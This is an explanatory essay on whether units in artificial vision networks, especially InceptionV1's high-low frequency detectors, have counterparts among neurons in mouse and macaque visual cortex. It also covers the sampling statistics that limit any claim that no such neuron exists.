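# Why "no biological counterpart" claims about artificial neurons are hard to establish

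## What does it mean to say that an artificial neuron has no biological counterpart?

An artificial vision network is a computer program that learns from many example images to recognise what a picture shows. It is made of layers of simple computing elements called artificial neurons, or units. The name and part of the design come from biology, and researchers have long compared units with neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in. Some units respond to the same things as neurons that physiologists had already described in animals. Others respond in ways that nobody has reported in any brain. The claim that such a unit has no biological counterpart leaves out so much that two people could both accept it and mean incompatible things.

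### Units and their descriptions

A unit multiplies each output from the layer below by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, which in many networks turns negative sums into zero. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), real neurons perform the same basic function, at least at an abstract level. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in these comparisons, one set of weights (a filter) slides across the whole image, and "unit" means the channel, which is the filter together with its outputs at every position.

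Because the network is software, a researcher can read every weight and measure a unit's response to any image as often as she likes, but she has to infer a description of the unit in words. Much of the evidence for such a description comes from three techniques, all of which Chris Olah and his collaborators used in the Circuits project, a series of articles analyzing the image classifier InceptionV1. Feature visualization starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Because each change is chosen to raise the response, the finished image shows something that causes the unit to respond. Dataset examples are the photographs from a large natural collection that produce the strongest responses. A tuning curve plots the unit's response as the researcher varies one property of a synthetic image, such as its orientation.

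Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, applied all three to a family of fifteen units about a third of the way through InceptionV1. The visualizations had fine detail on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The top photographs for one unit included a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, but also the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. No object ends where the metal meets the screen, so the unit could not simply be a detector of object boundaries. For the tuning curves, the researchers rendered patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

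Testing what a unit responds to can identify what it detects fairly well, though not completely. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven lines of evidence that certain units detect curves, but acknowledge that some rare second kind of stimulus might also activate them. They also describe a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no visible feature in common. They call such units polysemantic. Labels can also mislead. The same group's *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) sorts 1,056 units into families it calls "ad-hoc, human defined", and describes a unit whose responses correlated best with cats but which seems to detect left-oriented whiskers. Someone looking for that unit's counterpart in a brain would search for quite different neurons depending on whether it was labelled a cat detector or a whisker detector.

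### Neurons, tuning and recording

In neuroscience, a neuron's tuning is how its response depends on the stimulus. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) divides tuning into selectivity (which features evoke the strongest response) and invariance (which changes to the image leave the response strong). A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where a stimulus can change the neuron's response.

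The textbook *Biological and Computer Vision* describes how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and macaques and found neurons that respond best to a bar at a particular angle. What they called simple cells respond to a striped pattern only if the angle is right and the light and dark stripes fall in the right places. Complex cells also need the right angle but tolerate a shift of the stripes. The same image may therefore be the best stimulus for both a simple cell and a complex cell, which can then be told apart only by their invariance to such shifts. This also applies to artificial neurons, so a single "favourite image" is weak evidence that an artificial neuron does or doesn't match a biological one.

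The relevant biological neurons lie along the ventral visual stream, a chain of cortical areas that processes shape and object identity. In primates, the stream runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Along the way, receptive fields grow larger and neurons respond to more complex stimuli, from oriented edges in V1 to bits of contour in V4 and objects and faces in IT.

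Recording from these areas is slow and partial. An electrode picks up electrical activity near its tip, often from several neurons at once. In two-photon calcium imaging, a microscope tracks a fluorescent indicator that brightens when a neuron fires. Ding and colleagues used calcium imaging on awake mice while showing them 5,100 natural photographs for half a second each. A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings, unlike an artificial unit's, so they showed 100 of the photographs ten times each to measure the variation.

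### What the claim leaves open

Suppose someone asserts that a unit *u* has no biological counterpart. Spelled out, the assertion is that no neuron *n* in some population *P* stands in some relation *R* to the unit, under some description *d* of that unit, over some set of stimuli *S*:

for every *n* in *P*, not *R*(*n*, *d*(*u*); *S*)

Until the speaker fixes *P*, *S*, *d* and *R*, there is nothing definite to be true or false.

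A claim that an artificial neuron has no biological counterpart needs to specify which animals it covers. "Biological" might mean mouse, macaque or any animal with eyes, and the choice matters even within V1. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues contrast neurons in primate V1, whose receptive fields resemble Gabor patches (small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges), with those in mouse V1, where the most effective images have a more complex spatial structure. A unit without a match in macaque V1 could therefore have one in mouse V1. The claim also needs to specify the animals' age, since early visual experience shapes cortical tuning.

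Even "macaque IT" can be too broad a description of what was searched. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses recordings from two macaques that viewed 22,248 photographs of objects, and it analyzes only the recording channels that responded reliably across repeats (157 of 320 in one animal and 141 of 256 in the other). A search of that dataset for a unit's counterpart would therefore cover 298 channels, about half of the total, each of which pools the activity of several neurons. Those channels are a perfectly good population to search, provided that the conclusion specifies them.

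The stimuli restrict the claim in the same way. A neuron and an artificial unit may respond similarly to every photograph of an object but differently to striped patterns, or the reverse. In the standard method, described by the neuroscience blog xcorr in *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, researchers show the same images to the network and the animal, then record the responses in two tables with one row per image. The tables omit any similarity or difference that would appear only with other images. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, warned that conclusions about neural responses could change substantially once researchers moved from hundreds of neurons and images to thousands.

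Whether a unit has a counterpart also depends on how the unit is described. If a high-low frequency detector is described as "a unit that responds to fine detail on the left and coarse pattern on the right", its counterpart must respond to the same thing. If it is described as "one of several cues to where an object ends", which is how InceptionV1 mostly uses it, many neurons might qualify. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) want researchers to state which level of description they are using, and borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what physical parts it is made of. They give the example of a cash register, which adds, may do so in decimal or binary, and may be made of mechanical parts or silicon. Two registers can therefore be counterparts in what they compute even if they have no parts in common.

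The relation is the least visible of the four choices, and changing only the relation can change whether a unit has a counterpart. Three of the candidates that xcorr discusses are one-to-one correspondence, in which each unit pairs off with a neuron; orthogonal correspondence, in which the distances between the responses to different images are the same in both systems; and linear correspondence, in which weighted sums of responses in one system reproduce the responses in the other. Schubert and colleagues found that each high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 combines high-frequency detection on one side with low-frequency detection on the other. A cortex might have neurons for fine texture on the left and neurons for coarse pattern on the right, but no neuron for the combination. The unit would then have no one-to-one counterpart, but it would have a linear one, because a weighted sum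 of the two kinds of neuron would come close to its response (apart from the final nonlinear step).

The speaker must also decide how similar a biological neuron has to be to count as a counterpart, and there may be no natural cutoff. *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations* reports that neurons in mouse V1, grouped by how they respond to images, form a continuum. If there are no clean gaps between functional types, the researcher has to choose where to draw the line between "similar" and "different".

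People who call a unit new may also mean different things. They may mean that its tuning is new, so that no neuron's response depends on the stimulus in the same way. They may mean that its coding scheme is new, since a network may use one unit for a feature that cortex represents across many neurons. Macaque V1 seems to represent coarse patterns in this distributed way. *Spatial frequency encoding and decoding in macaque V1* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) reports robust population coding of these patterns, although few single neurons are selective for them. Or they may mean that the unit's circuit role is new, which depends on its inputs and outputs. By this criterion, a neuron with identical tuning but different connections would not count as a counterpart.

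### Not reported, not found, not there

With all of this settled, the claim still comes in three strengths, and people slide between them easily.

The weakest version of the claim is that no match has been reported in the scientific literature. A reader can check this by searching the literature, but a single new paper could overturn it. Olah and colleagues came near to this claim when they hoped that networks might predict features "previously unknown but could then be found in biology", and added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. The later article on those detectors is more cautious still. Schubert and colleagues wrote that the units "seem more surprising" than curve detectors, which physiologists had already found in animals, but this describes only what the researchers expected. They ended by speculating that frequency detection "might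 well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems", which is nearly the opposite of a claim of absence. Yet the ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, summarises the article as being about "a previously undocumented family of feature detectors". It is unclear from the summary whether this means undocumented in networks or in brains, so someone who hasn't read the article could easily assume it means brains.

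A stronger claim is that researchers looked in a particular dataset and found no match. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, used responses from macaque IT to predict the responses of network units, and separated "common" units, which IT shares, from "unique" units "lacking such alignment". Their result is limited to the neurons, images and prediction method they used, though the word "unique" can suggest more. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) defines unique units as the 20% that the neural recordings predict worst, so a fifth of the units in any network would be unique, even in a near-perfect replica of the cortex. Muzellec and Kar go beyond their dataset when they write of a "genuine representational mismatch" between networks and brains, but the phrase refers to an overall asymmetry in how well each side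 predicts the other, not to the absence of a matching neuron for any given unit.

The strongest claim is that no match exists. None of these papers asserts this, and for good reason, since it is a claim about every neuron in the population, including those nobody has recorded. One matching neuron would refute it, while proving it would require testing the whole population with suitable images. A long run of failures can still make it more probable if the search had a fair chance of success. Researchers can settle the matter for a small, closed population, such as the 298 channels above, by testing every member. They cannot do the same for macaque IT as a whole, let alone for brains in general.

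Occasionally, a known physical limit is enough to establish that a unit has no biological counterpart, without recording any neurons. For example, an animal whose eyes cannot tell red from green cannot have a neuron that matches a unit distinguishing the two. But no such limit rules out a neuron that responds to fine texture next to a coarse pattern.

Positive claims need much less evidence. ScienceBlog's *Do deep neural networks 'see' like you and I?* quotes Dean Pospisil of the University of Washington as saying that networks contain single units that "respond in remarkably similar ways" to neurons in the visual system. A few well-measured pairs would have been enough to support him, no matter how many other units matched nothing, though he still needed to specify the relation and the set of stimuli. Similarly, to support the "new type of invariance" they report in mouse V1, Ding and colleagues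 need only show neurons that have it, without surveying the rest of the brain. In calling it "new", they make the weakest kind of claim, that earlier researchers had not reported it. The neurons respond to a fine texture in one part of the receptive field and a coarser fixed pattern in the other, which somewhat resembles what Schubert and colleagues had described in InceptionV1 five years before.

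## What happened when an unexpected network feature was found in mouse cortex?

When Schubert and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors in January 2021, they cited no biological neuron that behaved like the detectors. Five years later, Ding and colleagues reported neurons in mouse V1 that behave similarly. Their experiments were designed to find out which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, and they mention the resemblance to the network only when discussing their results.

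### The fifteen units

The units are in mixed3a, a layer of InceptionV1. The tuning curves are the best evidence for what the units detect, because the researchers controlled the stimulus. They varied both its orientation and the ratio between its two frequencies, so they could see whether a unit's preferred direction stayed the same as the ratio changed. They had to rotate the stimulus through a full circle because, unlike a bar, a high-low pattern looks different after half a turn, with its fine detail on the opposite side. Each unit responds to a limited range of orientations and so has a polarity, meaning that a unit that prefers fine detail on the left responds much less when the fine detail is on the right.

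Feature visualization alone can miss a very different image that a unit responds to just as well. For unit 136, Schubert and colleagues therefore optimized a batch of images together, adding a reward for differences between them. The contrast between frequencies still appeared in every image.

The detectors' inputs are also consistent with this. Each detector receives signals from one group of units for fine texture and another for coarse texture. When the researchers tested the two groups with striped patterns, the orientation of the stripes had little effect on either group's response.

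Similar units turned up in three other networks: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, a family of single units showed the effect and together covered the full circle of directions. The units were also at nearly the same depth, measured as a layer's position divided by the number of layers: about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. The evidence for these three networks is weaker than for InceptionV1, because *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports tuning curves only for InceptionV1. It is weaker still for networks with different training data. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of pictures of scenes, the researchers found what they called "candidate" detectors for three directions. So the feature doesn't seem to be specific to one architecture, but how far it depends on the training photographs is less clear.

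### A model of each neuron

The mouse result first appeared in 2022 as a conference poster by Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. "Phase" is a term from the study of complex cells, where it means the position of the stripes in a striped pattern. A preprint followed in 2023 and the article in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, by which time the group called the property bipartite invariance.

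Their method, the inception loop, runs over two days. On the first day, a mouse on a treadmill, with its head held still, views the 5,100 photographs in greyscale while a microscope records thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1. Overnight, the researchers train a digital twin, a model that predicts how each of those neurons will respond to a new image. The twin averages the predictions of four small convolutional networks. Each network has three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons, and a separate set of weights for each neuron that uses the layers' output to predict its response. Other parts of the model correct for eye movements, running and pupil size.

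To score the twin, Ding and colleagues kept the 100 repeated photographs out of training. Because a neuron's response varies between showings, even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, so they divided the correlation by an estimate of the highest value any model could reach:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

Here CC_abs is the correlation between the predicted responses and the averaged recorded ones, and CC_max is the highest correlation possible given the neuron's own variability. The median CC_norm was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, which is about as good as models of mouse V1 get. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the twin accounted for only about half of the predictable variance. An image designed to excite the twin could easily do so because of the twin's errors.

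The next step is to synthesize images. For each neuron the researchers first made a most exciting input (MEI), which is in effect a feature visualization of the twin's version of that neuron. An MEI shows what a neuron selects, but nothing about what it tolerates. They therefore went on to make a set of twenty "varied exciting inputs" (VEIs), which all had to excite the neuron while looking as different from one another as possible. Ding, Tran and colleagues, in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the preprint version of April 2025, give the quantity that the optimization minimizes:

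L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_MEI, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

In this formula, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the MEI's. Once every image reaches that level, the first term is zero and only the second affects the result, by increasing the distance between the two most similar images. λ is the weight of the second term, and the researchers used the largest value that kept all twenty images above 85%. The twin's predictions suggest that the neuron's strong response depends on the features all the finished images share, not on those that vary among them.

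The researchers also ran this procedure on simulated simple and complex cells, whose tuning they already knew. They added noise to the simulated responses, trained the same kind of model on them and synthesized the images. The simple cells produced twenty nearly identical striped patches. The complex cells produced patches with the stripes in different positions, as expected. For many real neurons, unlike either simulated type, one part of the image stayed the same across the set, while the other part looked like different cut-outs from a single sheet of texture.

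### Back to the living neurons

A digital twin is itself a convolutional network, so its images might resemble network features for that reason alone. The second day of the experiment helps check this, because the researchers found the same neurons again under the microscope and showed the mouse the synthesized images.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the VEIs evoked on average 75% of the response to the MEI, compared with the 85% or more that the model had predicted. Ding and colleagues also tested two kinds of control image, both closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs. Images made by changing the MEI in random directions evoked 55% of the response to the VEIs, and patches of natural photographs evoked 63%. A rough resemblance to the MEI was therefore not enough to explain the neurons' responses to the VEIs. The VEIs were also distinguishable to the mice, despite their poor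 eyesight. Using the activity of the whole recorded population, a simple classifier could distinguish two of a neuron's VEIs with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test the two-part description itself, the researchers made two further kinds of image, which correspond to two hypotheses about what a neuron tolerates. For the "full-texture" images they synthesized one large sheet of texture per neuron and filled the entire receptive field with random cut-outs from it. A neuron that tolerates shifts everywhere should respond well to all of these. For the "partial-texture" images they split the receptive field in two:

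image = m_V · T + m_F · MEI

The mask m_V covers the part where the VEIs varied most, which is filled with a random cut-out of the texture T. The mask m_F covers the rest, which is copied unchanged from the MEI. In living neurons, the full-texture images evoked only 31% of the response to the VEIs, while the partial-texture images evoked 86%. The response to the VEIs was itself about three quarters of the response to the MEI, so a partial-texture image evoked very roughly two thirds of the MEI response. Even so, the gap between 31% and 86% is the study's most direct evidence that these neurons tolerate shifts in one part of the receptive field and not in the other.

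The variable part of the MEI contributes more than the fixed part. When the researchers blanked out the fixed part, living neurons still gave 74% of their response, but when they blanked out the variable part, the response fell to 33%. Both figures are probably a little high, since the blanking left some of the unwanted part visible around the edges. The content of the fixed part still matters, since replacing it with random pieces of photographs in the partial-texture images cut the response to 55%.

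Ding and colleagues used electrodes in six more mice to check whether the microscope could have produced the bipartite result by merging neighbouring cells. If one cell preferred a texture and the other a fixed pattern, their combined signal would look bipartite although neither cell was. Signals that clearly mixed several neurons did score higher on the measure of bipartite invariance, so the concern was reasonable. But signals that seemed to come from single neurons scored about the same as the cells recorded with the microscope, and among these single-neuron signals the score was unrelated to a standard sign of contamination.

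The averages above are weighted towards more invariant neurons, because in nine of the 14 mice the researchers picked neurons for the second day from those with relatively high invariance. In the other five, they picked at random among neurons that responded reliably and that the twin predicted well, and they report that the findings held there too.

### The evidence about frequency

The link with InceptionV1 depends on frequency, but none of the experiments on living neurons varied frequency on its own. The evidence about frequency comes from the digital twin.

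Ding and colleagues examined the partial-texture images of 1,200 randomly selected neurons. The texture in the variable part was finer than the pattern in the fixed part for 76.5% of the neurons, and fewer than 5% showed the opposite. Simulated simple and complex cells had at most a marginal bias. The researchers then pasted patches of photographs into one part or the other and recorded the predicted responses. Predicted responses tended to be stronger with finer content in the variable part for 64.8% of neurons, and with coarser content in the fixed part for 79.1%. These tendencies were weak, with median correlations of only 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

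The result about boundaries also comes from the model. The researchers started with 11,788 photographs of birds in which people had marked each bird's outline, and replaced the bird and its background with stripes. They made equal numbers of four kinds of image: the same stripes everywhere, stripes that changed orientation at the outline, stripes that changed frequency there, and stripes that changed both. For 99.1% of neurons, the crop with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary.

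This number is less decisive than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of image contain a boundary, so choosing at random would already give up to 75%. The comparison with simulated cells is more informative, because 83.3% of the simple cells and 75% of the complex cells preferred the same stripes everywhere. Among the real neurons, 39.2% preferred a change in frequency alone and 38.3% preferred a change in both frequency and orientation. The preferred crop therefore involved a change in frequency for 77.5% of them, compared with about half expected by chance. Another 21.6% preferred a change in orientation alone, which is not what a high-low frequency detector responds to.

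The University of Göttingen's press release, *How mice see* (2026), doesn't clearly separate the experimental results from the model's. It quotes Alexander Ecker, one of the paper's authors, as saying that experiments in mouse brains confirmed the properties the model had predicted, and it describes the difference in frequency as the key factor. Ecker's statement is fair for the two-part structure, but the support from living neurons for the frequency difference is indirect. The partial-texture images drove the neurons well, and most of them presumably had finer detail in the variable part, but nobody recorded how a neuron responded when only the frequency in one part was changed.

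### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the network's detectors, and suggest that biological and artificial vision may both use it to find boundaries. The table compares the structure with the detectors.

| Property | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Bipartite neurons in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail in one part, coarse pattern in the other | Yes, by three kinds of test | Yes for about three quarters of neurons, according to the model |
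| Content of the coarse part | No particular pattern reported | One fixed pattern, confirmed in living neurons |
| Shifts of the fine texture | No direct measurement | Tolerated, confirmed in living neurons |
| Swapping the two sides | Response drops | No direct test |
| Link with boundaries | Also responds where no object ends | Prefers boundaries, according to the model |
| Colour | Visualizations show green and magenta on the fine side | Greyscale images only |

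The network and the mouse neurons differ most in the coarse part. In the network, the inputs on the coarse side respond to low frequencies in general and mostly ignore orientation, whereas a mouse neuron needs a specific pattern there, in a specific place. In a test designed for another purpose, Ding and colleagues let both parts of the image vary, each with its own sheet of texture, as if the neuron tolerated shifts on both sides. The digital twin's predicted responses fell to 69% of those to the partial-texture images. If high-low frequency detectors respond regardless of the exact pattern on their coarse side, the typical bipartite neuron differs from them in its invariance, even where both prefer the same combination of frequencies.

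The comparison can't go the other way yet, because nobody has measured shift tolerance in the network units. A convolutional channel applies the same filter at every position, so when the whole pattern moves, the response moves with it. But the response at a single position may not stay strong when the fine texture shifts and the coarse side stays still. The batch of varied images for unit 136 suggests some tolerance of this kind but doesn't measure it.

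Polarity is another gap. Schubert and colleagues showed that each unit prefers fine detail on a particular side, and that units in the next layer often respond roughly the same way whichever side it is on. In the mouse, the model's results for the bird images hint at a polarity. When the stripes differed in frequency, the variable part tended to line up with the finer stripes in 66.4% of neurons and with the coarser ones in 23.4%. Most neurons therefore seem to have a polarity, but it is less uniform than in the network, and the main results don't show whether the neurons together cover every direction, as the fifteen units do.

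The feature found in mice might also not carry over to monkeys or people, because it involves dividing up the receptive field. Earlier studies had found complex MEIs in mouse V1, which implied that a neuron's orientation tuning would vary from place to place within its receptive field. Fu and colleagues tested this with small patches of moving stripes and found such variation, which the classical account of primate V1 does not predict. Ding and colleagues themselves call for a comparison with primates. The scale also differs. In the bird images, the "high" frequencies had one cycle of light and dark for every 6 to 16 degrees of the mouse's view, and a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. The two systems could therefore share a contrast between relatively high and low frequencies, rather than a particular pair of frequencies.

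The fifteen units have counterparts in mouse cortex if they are described loosely. Many mouse neurons seem to respond best to fine detail in one part of the receptive field and a coarser pattern in the other, and a group studying a different problem reached this result with different methods. If the description also includes invariance, the match is partial for the coarse part and untested for the fine part.

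A direct test would show the same images to both systems. The abstract of the April 2025 preprint suggests that this was done, stating that similar patterns "strongly activate certain units in artificial neural networks". But neither the results nor the methods describe such an experiment, and the discussion only notes a "striking resemblance" to the published description of the detectors. The abstract of the 2026 article omits the sentence. The claimed parallel is therefore based on comparing two sets of findings obtained with different stimuli. Researchers could do much of the missing test without new animals by running the mouse neurons' partial-texture images through InceptionV1 and the network's rotating high-low patterns through the digital twins. If the network's units kept responding when the fixed part of the mouse images changed to some other coarse pattern, while the twins' predicted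 responses fell, the difference in invariance would be real.

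## How much does it show that no recorded neuron matches?

Physiologists had recorded from mouse V1 for years without reporting the neurons that Ding and colleagues later described there. Someone who had searched those earlier recordings for a high-low frequency detector would probably have found no match, and would have been wrong to conclude much from that. How much a failed search shows depends on how likely it was to succeed if a match existed. The number of neurons in the sample gives at least a rough estimate of that likelihood.

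### A census and a sample

Researchers can test every unit in an artificial network. For example, they can run any image through all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers. If none of them responds in a certain way, that rules out the response for those units and images.

Nobody can do this with a cortex, partly because researchers can record from an animal for only a limited time. Ding and colleagues took about 90 minutes to show their photographs, including repeats and the grey screens in between. They also ran more than 41 million image crops through their digital twins. Showing that many to a living mouse at the same pace would take about 14 months without a break. The nearest thing to a census in biology is a complete wiring map of a very small brain, which lists cells and connections but not responses.

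The other limit is the number of neurons. Mouse V1 has about 476,000 in each hemisphere, according to Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*. They broke the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained those from neurons and counted samples under a microscope. The number is an average over four mice, corrected upward by a third to a half for tissue lost in cutting. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses a cruder method, multiplying the volume of V1 by a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Its measurements for the mouse would give a lower figure of 360,000. For the macaque, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, give approximate totals for both hemispheres of 190 million neurons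 in V1 and 70 million in IT.

The recordings are tiny by comparison. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 multi-unit sites (electrodes that each pick up several neurons) in the IT of two macaques. Using strict criteria, they could isolate only 40 single IT neurons. Recent studies still use samples of this size. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* tests its networks against 168 IT sites, and the 157 and 141 reliable channels mentioned earlier come from recordings made with THINGS, a large collection of object photographs. Mouse imaging records far more neurons, with 33,714 in Ding and colleagues' study. But those came from 14 mice, about 2,400 from each, which is half a percent of the neurons in V1 in one hemisphere.

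If researchers could record only 168 of InceptionV1's first 1,056 units, chosen at random, they would have an 84% chance of missing unit 136, the high-low frequency detector that Schubert and colleagues examined most closely, and a 7% chance of missing all fifteen such detectors.

Cadieu and colleagues deliberately imposed a handicap like this before comparing networks with IT, matching the number of network features to the number of recordings and matching the noise. They report that these corrections dramatically changed the results, and they suspect that some earlier comparisons made without them were misleading. They were comparing how well networks and IT separate object categories, but a search for counterparts could take the same precaution. Researchers could pick a type of unit that they know a network contains, sample the network as sparsely and noisily as they sample cortex, and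 count how often their search finds that type.

### The chance of missing a type

Let *f* be the fraction of neurons in the population that match the unit, and *n* the number of neurons sampled, each chosen independently and at random. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the experiment would recognize a matching neuron if it recorded one. Any one neuron in the sample then yields a recognized match with probability *fd*, and fails to with probability 1 − *fd*. The search as a whole misses only if every neuron fails:

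P(miss) = (1 − *fd*)^*n*

If detection is perfect (*d* = 1) and one IT neuron in a hundred matches the unit, the probability that none of 168 independent neurons matches is 0.99^168, or about 0.18. If one in a thousand matches, the probability under the same assumption is 0.85. One in a thousand would still mean about 70,000 neurons in macaque IT.

The formula doesn't include the size of the population. As with an opinion poll, the result depends on the number sampled, provided that the sample is a small part of the whole. A sample of 168 is as informative about IT as it would be about a brain area a tenth of the size.

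The formula can also be run backwards, to ask how common a type could be and still escape. Setting P(miss) to 0.05 with *d* = 1 gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so:

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

The statistical rule of three puts an upper limit on the fraction of neurons that match. If none of *n* neurons matches, we can say with 95% confidence that the fraction is below about 3/*n*, because if it were higher, a search of that size would find a match at least 95% of the time.

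| Sample | *n* | P(miss) if 1 in 100 match | P(miss) if 1 in 1,000 match | Upper limit on *f* after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single IT neurons, Cadieu and colleagues | 40 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 7.5% |
| Multi-unit IT sites, Cadieu and colleagues | 168 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 1.8% |
| Reliable IT channels, THINGS | 298 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.0% |
| Mouse V1 neurons shown synthesized images, Ding and colleagues | 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.6% |
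| All mouse V1 neurons, Ding and colleagues | 33,714 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.009% |

The 1.8% limit for macaque IT is more than a million cells. The 0.009% limit for mouse V1 is only about 43 cells per hemisphere, so if a search of all 33,714 recorded neurons found no match, V1 would seem to contain very few neurons of the type, if any.

But the right value of *n* depends on what counts as a match. Ding and colleagues recorded and modelled 33,714 neurons, synthesized sets of varied images to excite 10,228 of them, and tested these images on 500 living neurons. If a match requires an invariance confirmed in a living animal, only the 500 count, and the limit is 0.6%, nearly seventy times the limit from all 33,714.

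The detection probability, *d*, matters as much as *n* because it multiplies *f*. With *d* = 0.1, a type that makes up 1% of IT is as hard to find as a perfectly detectable type that makes up 0.1%. A sample of 168 neurons would then miss it with probability 0.85, compared with 0.18 if detection were perfect. The general upper limit on *f* is 3/(*nd*), but hardly anyone who reports a failed search estimates *d*.

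Digital twins of mouse V1 suggest that about three quarters of its neurons combine a finer texture with a coarser fixed pattern. Even if only a quarter did, a sample of 20 neurons would have just a 0.3% chance of including none of them. Earlier experimenters must therefore have recorded many such neurons but had no way to recognize them, partly because of the images they used.

When researchers test many units against one set of recordings, some units will go unmatched only because the sample was small. Suppose that 1,000 different units each have counterparts that make up 1% of IT. With 168 independent neurons and perfect detection, about 185 of those units will still have no match.

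### From a failed search to a probability

P(miss) is the probability that a search fails given that the type exists. Most people want to know something else, which is how probable it is that the type doesn't exist, given that the search failed. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' rule and a starting probability *p* that the type is absent. If the type is absent, the search is certain to fail (assuming no false alarms), so:

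P(absent | no match) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *fd*)^*n*)

Suppose the prior odds are even, 168 neurons are recorded and detection is perfect. If the type would make up 1% of neurons wherever it exists, a failed search raises the probability that it is absent from 0.5 to 0.84. If it would make up 0.1%, the probability rises only to 0.54.

In practice nobody knows what *f* would be, and the answer depends heavily on the guess. Someone who thinks that 1% and 0.1% are equally likely ends up at 0.66. Someone who thinks that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely ends up at 0.994 from the same recordings, because under that assumption a large part of the cortex would very probably match, and a sample of 168 neurons would almost certainly include a match. A confident conclusion from a sample this small therefore comes mostly from assuming that the type would be common.

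Repeating the search helps only a little. After the first failure, the person who was split between 1% and 0.1% should put 82% of their remaining belief that the type exists on 0.1%, since a more common type would probably have turned up. A second sample of 168 with no match raises the probability of absence only from 0.66 to 0.73.

The initial probability that no counterpart exists also needs defending. High-low frequency detectors turned up in four networks of different design, so someone might expect them in brains too and set that probability at 20%. With *f* at 1%, the same failed search would then raise it to 57%, which is a large increase but far from enough to establish that no counterpart exists.

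### Why real recordings do worse than the formula

All these numbers depend on the assumption that experimenters sample neurons at random. They don't, and nearly every departure from random sampling makes a failed search weaker evidence that no matching neuron exists.

An electrode detects a neuron by the voltage change when it fires, so recordings favor large cells, which produce larger changes, and cells that fire often. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (2005), in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, listed this bias among the main reasons to doubt the standard account of V1. They multiplied the share of V1 neurons that recordings represent by the share of those neurons' responses that models can explain in natural conditions, and roughly estimated that the field could account for only about 15% of what V1 does. The estimate is two decades old, and mouse imaging has since improved on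 both factors. But V1 is the most thoroughly studied area of the visual cortex, and IT is much less well understood.

Cell size may matter particularly in V1. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, a study of chimpanzees, notes that neurons in primate V1 are smaller on average and closer together than those in other cortical areas. It adds that small neurons tend to receive fewer inputs and probably do less to transform the signals that reach them. If so, the cells that electrodes tend to miss may be poor candidates for a feature that combines two different textures.

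Quiet cells are a more serious gap. In *How Silent Is the Brain?*, Shoham, O'Connor and Segev (2006) reviewed evidence for neurons that fire very rarely or only to very specific stimuli, and compared them to dark matter because the usual electrodes would hardly register them. A common estimate is that an electrode can pick up neurons within 50 micrometres of its tip. At the density of V1, that range holds about 80 neurons, of which experimenters usually manage to separate only a few. For a neuron that never shows up in a recording, *d* is zero. A type confined to such neurons could make up a tenth of the cortex and still be missed, however large *n* is.

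Researchers then discard some of what they do record. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* keeps a channel only if its responses to 100 test images, each shown about 30 times, agree well enough between two halves of the repeats (a reliability above 0.3). This removed nearly half of the channels. *Bidirectional representational alignment* requires a reliability of 0.7. Such filtering is a sensible way to remove noise, but it also removes any channel whose neurons did not respond to any of the test images, because the two halves then contain only noise.

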